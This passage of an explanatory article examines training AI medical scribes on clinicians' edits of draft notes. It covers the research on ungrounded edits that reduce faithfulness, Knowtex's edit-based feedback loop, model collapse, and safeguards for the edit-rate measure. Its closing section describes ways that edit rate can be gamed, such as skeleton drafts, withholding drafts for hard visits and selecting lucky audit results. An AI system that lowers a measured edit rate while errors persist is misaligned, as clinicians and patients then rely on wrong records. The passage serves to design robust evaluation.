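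loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(final) ÷ p₀(final)) − log(p(draft) ÷ p₀(draft))])

The probabilities p₀ come from the model before this training, β sets how strongly the pairs count, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model makes the final version more likely and the draft less likely.

The two methods treat the metoprolol notes differently.

| Final version | Fine-tuning on the final version | Preference pair |
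|---|---|---|
| A (dose corrected) | Write 50 mg | Prefer 50 mg to 25 mg |
| B (shorthand, wrong dose) | Write shorthand, and write 25 mg | Prefer shorthand, with little effect on the dose |
| C (signed unchanged) | Write the same draft again, including 25 mg | No effect, because the texts are identical |

Fine-tuning on Final C trains the model to repeat its own mistake. Even Final A can train the model to contradict the recording if the clinician said "twenty-five" aloud and changed the dose later.

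Early research mostly set such problems aside. Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, matched drafts of clinical notes with their edited versions word by word, then trained the model to produce what editors kept or added and avoid what they removed. They treated every clinician's edit as correct. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, built a system that inferred one user's preferences from repeated edits to news summaries and emails, but a program simulated all the edits. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, later compared several ways of training on edits in the same setting.

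A scribe that learns one user's style can lower the edit rate without correcting any errors. The clinician who wrote Final B changed 40% of the draft's words. Once the scribe has learned that clinician's shorthand, it writes "Start metoprolol 25 mg BID" and the edit rate drops to zero, but the dose is still wrong. Because the clinician no longer retypes the line, they may also lose a chance to notice the wrong dose.

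More detailed feedback may help. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to mark the passages they liked and disliked and say why. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each rewrite produced a separate preference pair. Training on these pairs worked better than training on ordinary rankings of two answers or on complete rewrites. In a clinical note, this kind of feedback would distinguish a change to the dose from a change to the shorthand. But it requires annotators to give reasons, and clinicians usually don't give reasons when they edit a note.

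### The experiment by Jeong and colleagues

The main danger in training on clinicians' final versions comes from ungrounded edits, which add information the software never received. If clinicians often add a potassium result this way, the model may learn to include one in such notes and make up the value.

Jeong and colleagues estimate that over 45% of edited notes contain an ungrounded edit. This is a share of notes, not edits, so a note with ten useful corrections and one ungrounded test result counts towards the 45%. The estimate draws on encounters from more than 50 specialties at several US institutions between 2023 and 2026.

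The researchers ran their training experiment on other data, because real edits to commercial drafts aren't public. They used 5,821 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records, and worked on the part of the discharge summary that describes the patient's stay. They created the edits in stages:

1. Three small open models (Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, with four to eight billion parameters) each drafted summaries from the patient's earlier notes.
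2. GPT-5.5 changed the medical content of each draft to match the summary that the patient's own clinician had written.
3. GPT-5.5 then changed the layout and style to match as well.

Nurse practitioners checked 25 of these simulated edits and found all of them reasonable. But the edits were much heavier than those in most clinics. Qwen's average draft grew from 107 words to 305, whereas the median note in the Davis pilot changed by 9%. The tagger classed about 28% of all edits to Llama's drafts as ungrounded.

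Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned each model on three versions of its edited summaries. The first kept all the edits. For the second, a filter undid the ungrounded edits by removing what GPT-5.5 had added, restoring what it had deleted, or putting the draft's wording back. For the third, a stricter filter also undid edits that the tagger judged to be personal preferences. The researchers didn't train on preference pairs, so the results may not apply to that method.

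For testing, the researchers set aside 100 admissions in which clinicians had already checked every claim in the original summary against the earlier notes. The researchers removed the unsupported claims from those summaries so that a model couldn't score points by guessing them. They used a second group of admissions to test whether the earlier notes supported what the models wrote.

Training on all the edits made the models' summaries more like the clinicians' and less faithful to the notes.

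| Model | Overlap with the clinician's medical terms (0 to 1) | Accuracy rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.229 before, 0.359 after | 2.32 before, 2.14 after |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.253 before, 0.380 after | 3.39 before, 1.94 after |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.290 before, 0.363 after | 2.92 before, 1.95 after |

All these changes were statistically significant, and two other measures of support in the notes also fell for every model. The clinicians' own summaries include information that isn't in the earlier notes, and training on them had the same drawback, so the simulated editing alone can't explain it.

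The researchers then removed a growing share of the ungrounded edits from Qwen's training data.

| Qwen's training data | Overlap with clinician's terms | Claims supported by the notes | Accuracy rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on edits | 0.253 | 90% | 3.4 |
| All edits | 0.380 | 75% | 1.9 |
| 30% of ungrounded edits removed | 0.382 | 78% | 2.2 |
| 50% removed | 0.372 | 81% | 2.4 |
| 75% removed | 0.376 | 83% | 2.7 |
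| All removed | 0.371 | 88% | 3.3 |

This is the paper's most persuasive result. Support in the notes recovered steadily, while the overlap with clinicians' terms hardly changed, so the ungrounded edits had caused most of the damage and little of the benefit. An imperfect filter would still help, which matters because the tagger makes many mistakes.

The percentages understate how much a reviewer would have to catch, because training also made the summaries longer. Qwen's summaries averaged 109 words before training, 280 after training on all the edits, and 220 after training without the ungrounded ones. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, each summary had about six times as many unsupported claims after training on all the edits as before training, and more than twice as many after training without the ungrounded ones.

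The strictest filter gave Qwen and Llama their best scores for support in the notes but smaller gains in overlap. Some edits that the tagger labeled personal were probably useful to other clinicians too, which is consistent with the tagger doing little better than chance on this question.

Nurse practitioners also compared the trained models' summaries of 10 admissions with the untrained models' summaries. In 8 of the 10, they judged the untrained model's summary better supported than that of the model trained on all edits. When the ungrounded edits were removed from the training data, they judged the trained model's summary better supported in 3 cases, equal in 6 and worse in 1. With the strictest filter, it was better in 5, equal in 1 and worse in 4. Ten admissions are enough to support the warning about unfiltered edits but too few to show which filter is better.

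The two lead authors did this work as interns at Abridge, which also funds the laboratory of the only author not affiliated with the company. Outsiders can't check the company's data from 30,000 encounters. The experiment seems less open to suspicion than the 45% estimate because it uses public records and its results count against the cheapest way for a scribe company to use its customers' edits.

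No clinician edited the trained models' summaries, so the training's effect on edit rates is unknown. Summaries that more closely resemble what clinicians write would probably get fewer edits, at least from reviewers who don't check each claim. A hospital that tracks only the edit rate could then see it fall while the number of invented details rises.

### Knowtex's feedback loop

Knowtex trains its scribe on the same edits it uses to measure the scribe's success. Kang and Zhang describe the company's benchmark, its training signal and the product's outcome as "the same quantity observed at different timescales". The software learns each clinician's preferences from signed notes and past edits, uses the last signed note to write the next draft, and trains on every correction.

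There is a good case for this design. Knowtex learns from a clinician who has just seen the patient and is about to sign a legal record, and it gets this feedback on every signed visit at no extra cost. Researchers often score drafts by their resemblance to a reference note, which may not be what the clinician needed. If corrections make Knowtex's later drafts more accurate, clinicians have less to fix and the higher score reflects a real improvement.

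The design works much less well when clinicians miss errors. Suppose a clinician signs Final C, which lists metoprolol at 25 mg instead of 50 mg. At the next visit, the scribe reads the signed note and drafts "Continue metoprolol 25 mg twice daily", and the clinician signs that too. Both notes score 100% on retention, so both raise the benchmark despite the wrong dose. If they also enter the training data as accepted text, the model is trained on the same error twice.

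The experiment with unfiltered edits suggests that corrections can also do harm. According to the preprint, every correction is fed back as training signal, and no filter is described for corrections that add information the scribe never had.

The claim that all three are one quantity is also too strong. Retention doesn't measure productivity, for example. Kang and Zhang cite a separate randomised study, which they co-wrote, as evidence that their software improved productivity and workflow in cancer clinics.

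Kang and Zhang accept that a signed note can be wrong. Knowtex's clinical quality team checks a sample of signed notes for factual consistency. Kang and Zhang call this audit independent, but the company runs it and keeps the results internal. A rigorous audit whose results weren't used for training would address much of the objection, but a buyer can't tell whether Knowtex has one.

### Training on text that nobody corrected

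In the January 2026 study by He and colleagues, each later generation of a model learned only from the previous one's output. This is an extreme version of such a loop, with no human corrections. Each generation started again from the same original model, so the decline came from the data, not from accumulated training.

When physicians edited the AI-drafted discharge summaries, they kept 59.1% of the text in the first generation, 47.7% in the second and less than 22% in the last two.

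The study used the physicians' edits to measure the decline but never as training data, so it can't show whether their corrections would have prevented it. The physicians had instructions to make each summary clinically acceptable, and they rewrote most of the text in the worst ones. Their evaluation therefore doesn't support He and colleagues' conclusion that human review fails in practice because fluent but unsafe text gets past hurried reviewers. Hurried reviewers might well have missed more, but nobody tested that.

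A hospital that retrains its AI scribe on reviewed notes falls somewhere between this experiment and training on human writing. The text that reviewers leave unchanged is the model's own, and if they keep most of each draft, it could make up most of the training data. Giving the model real source material may not be enough to keep its output varied. When He and colleagues trained successive generations of a model to describe chest X-rays, each generation was given the real images, but the share of unique reports fell from 96.2% to 0.9%.

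In tests on radiology reports, mixing human writing into the training data improved the model's predictions. The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. After four generations, perplexity was 211.5 with no human text, 8.2 with 25% human text and 6.2 with 75%. Adding more AI text made predictions worse, with a perplexity of 346.6. These tests used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so the figures are a poor guide to how much human writing a current scribe would need.

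A simple measure of quality, such as vocabulary size, can improve as the text gets worse. In a test with a newer model, Qwen3, the number of different words in its eye-clinic notes more than tripled, while terms for the types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent.

### Protecting the measure

One way to guard against gaming is to pair the edit rate with a measure that gets worse when someone games the edit rate. The system-authored share falls when the system produces skeleton drafts, the share of visits that receive a draft falls when a company withholds drafts for difficult visits, and the detection rate on planted errors falls when reviewers stop correcting mistakes. A draft full of text from the last visit can still score well on both retention and system-authored share, so hospitals also need to check whether the final version is accurate.

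An audit of final versions can do this if the company doesn't train on the audited notes. The hospital should choose the visits before the software drafts any notes, and include some where clinicians wrote the note themselves, in case the software skips difficult visits.

Even an audit becomes less reliable if developers use it repeatedly to choose between versions of their software. Suppose a company has ten versions that each make an error in 10% of notes on average, and it tests each one on a separate sample of 200 notes. The version that scores best will typically show an error rate of about 6.7% by luck alone. The hospital needs a fresh sample to estimate the true rate, which is still 10%.

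A company that trains on edits should also keep some clinicians' edits out of training. Suppose it chooses those clinicians at random, and both groups start with an edit rate of 20%. A year later, the rate is 8% among clinicians whose edits the company used and 18% among the others. Of the 12-point drop in the first group, 10 points probably come from the model learning those clinicians' own habits and needs, and 2 come from drafts that suit everyone better. The 18% is a fairer figure to publish than the 8%, though it still isn't an error rate.

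The training data need protection as well. He and colleagues want AI-generated text in records to be permanently labeled, so that developers can tell it from human writing and keep a minimum share of human writing. The company could also use audit logs to decide which notes to train on. If a clinician signed a 400-word draft unchanged after four seconds, the company has little reason to treat that text as approved and could leave the note out.
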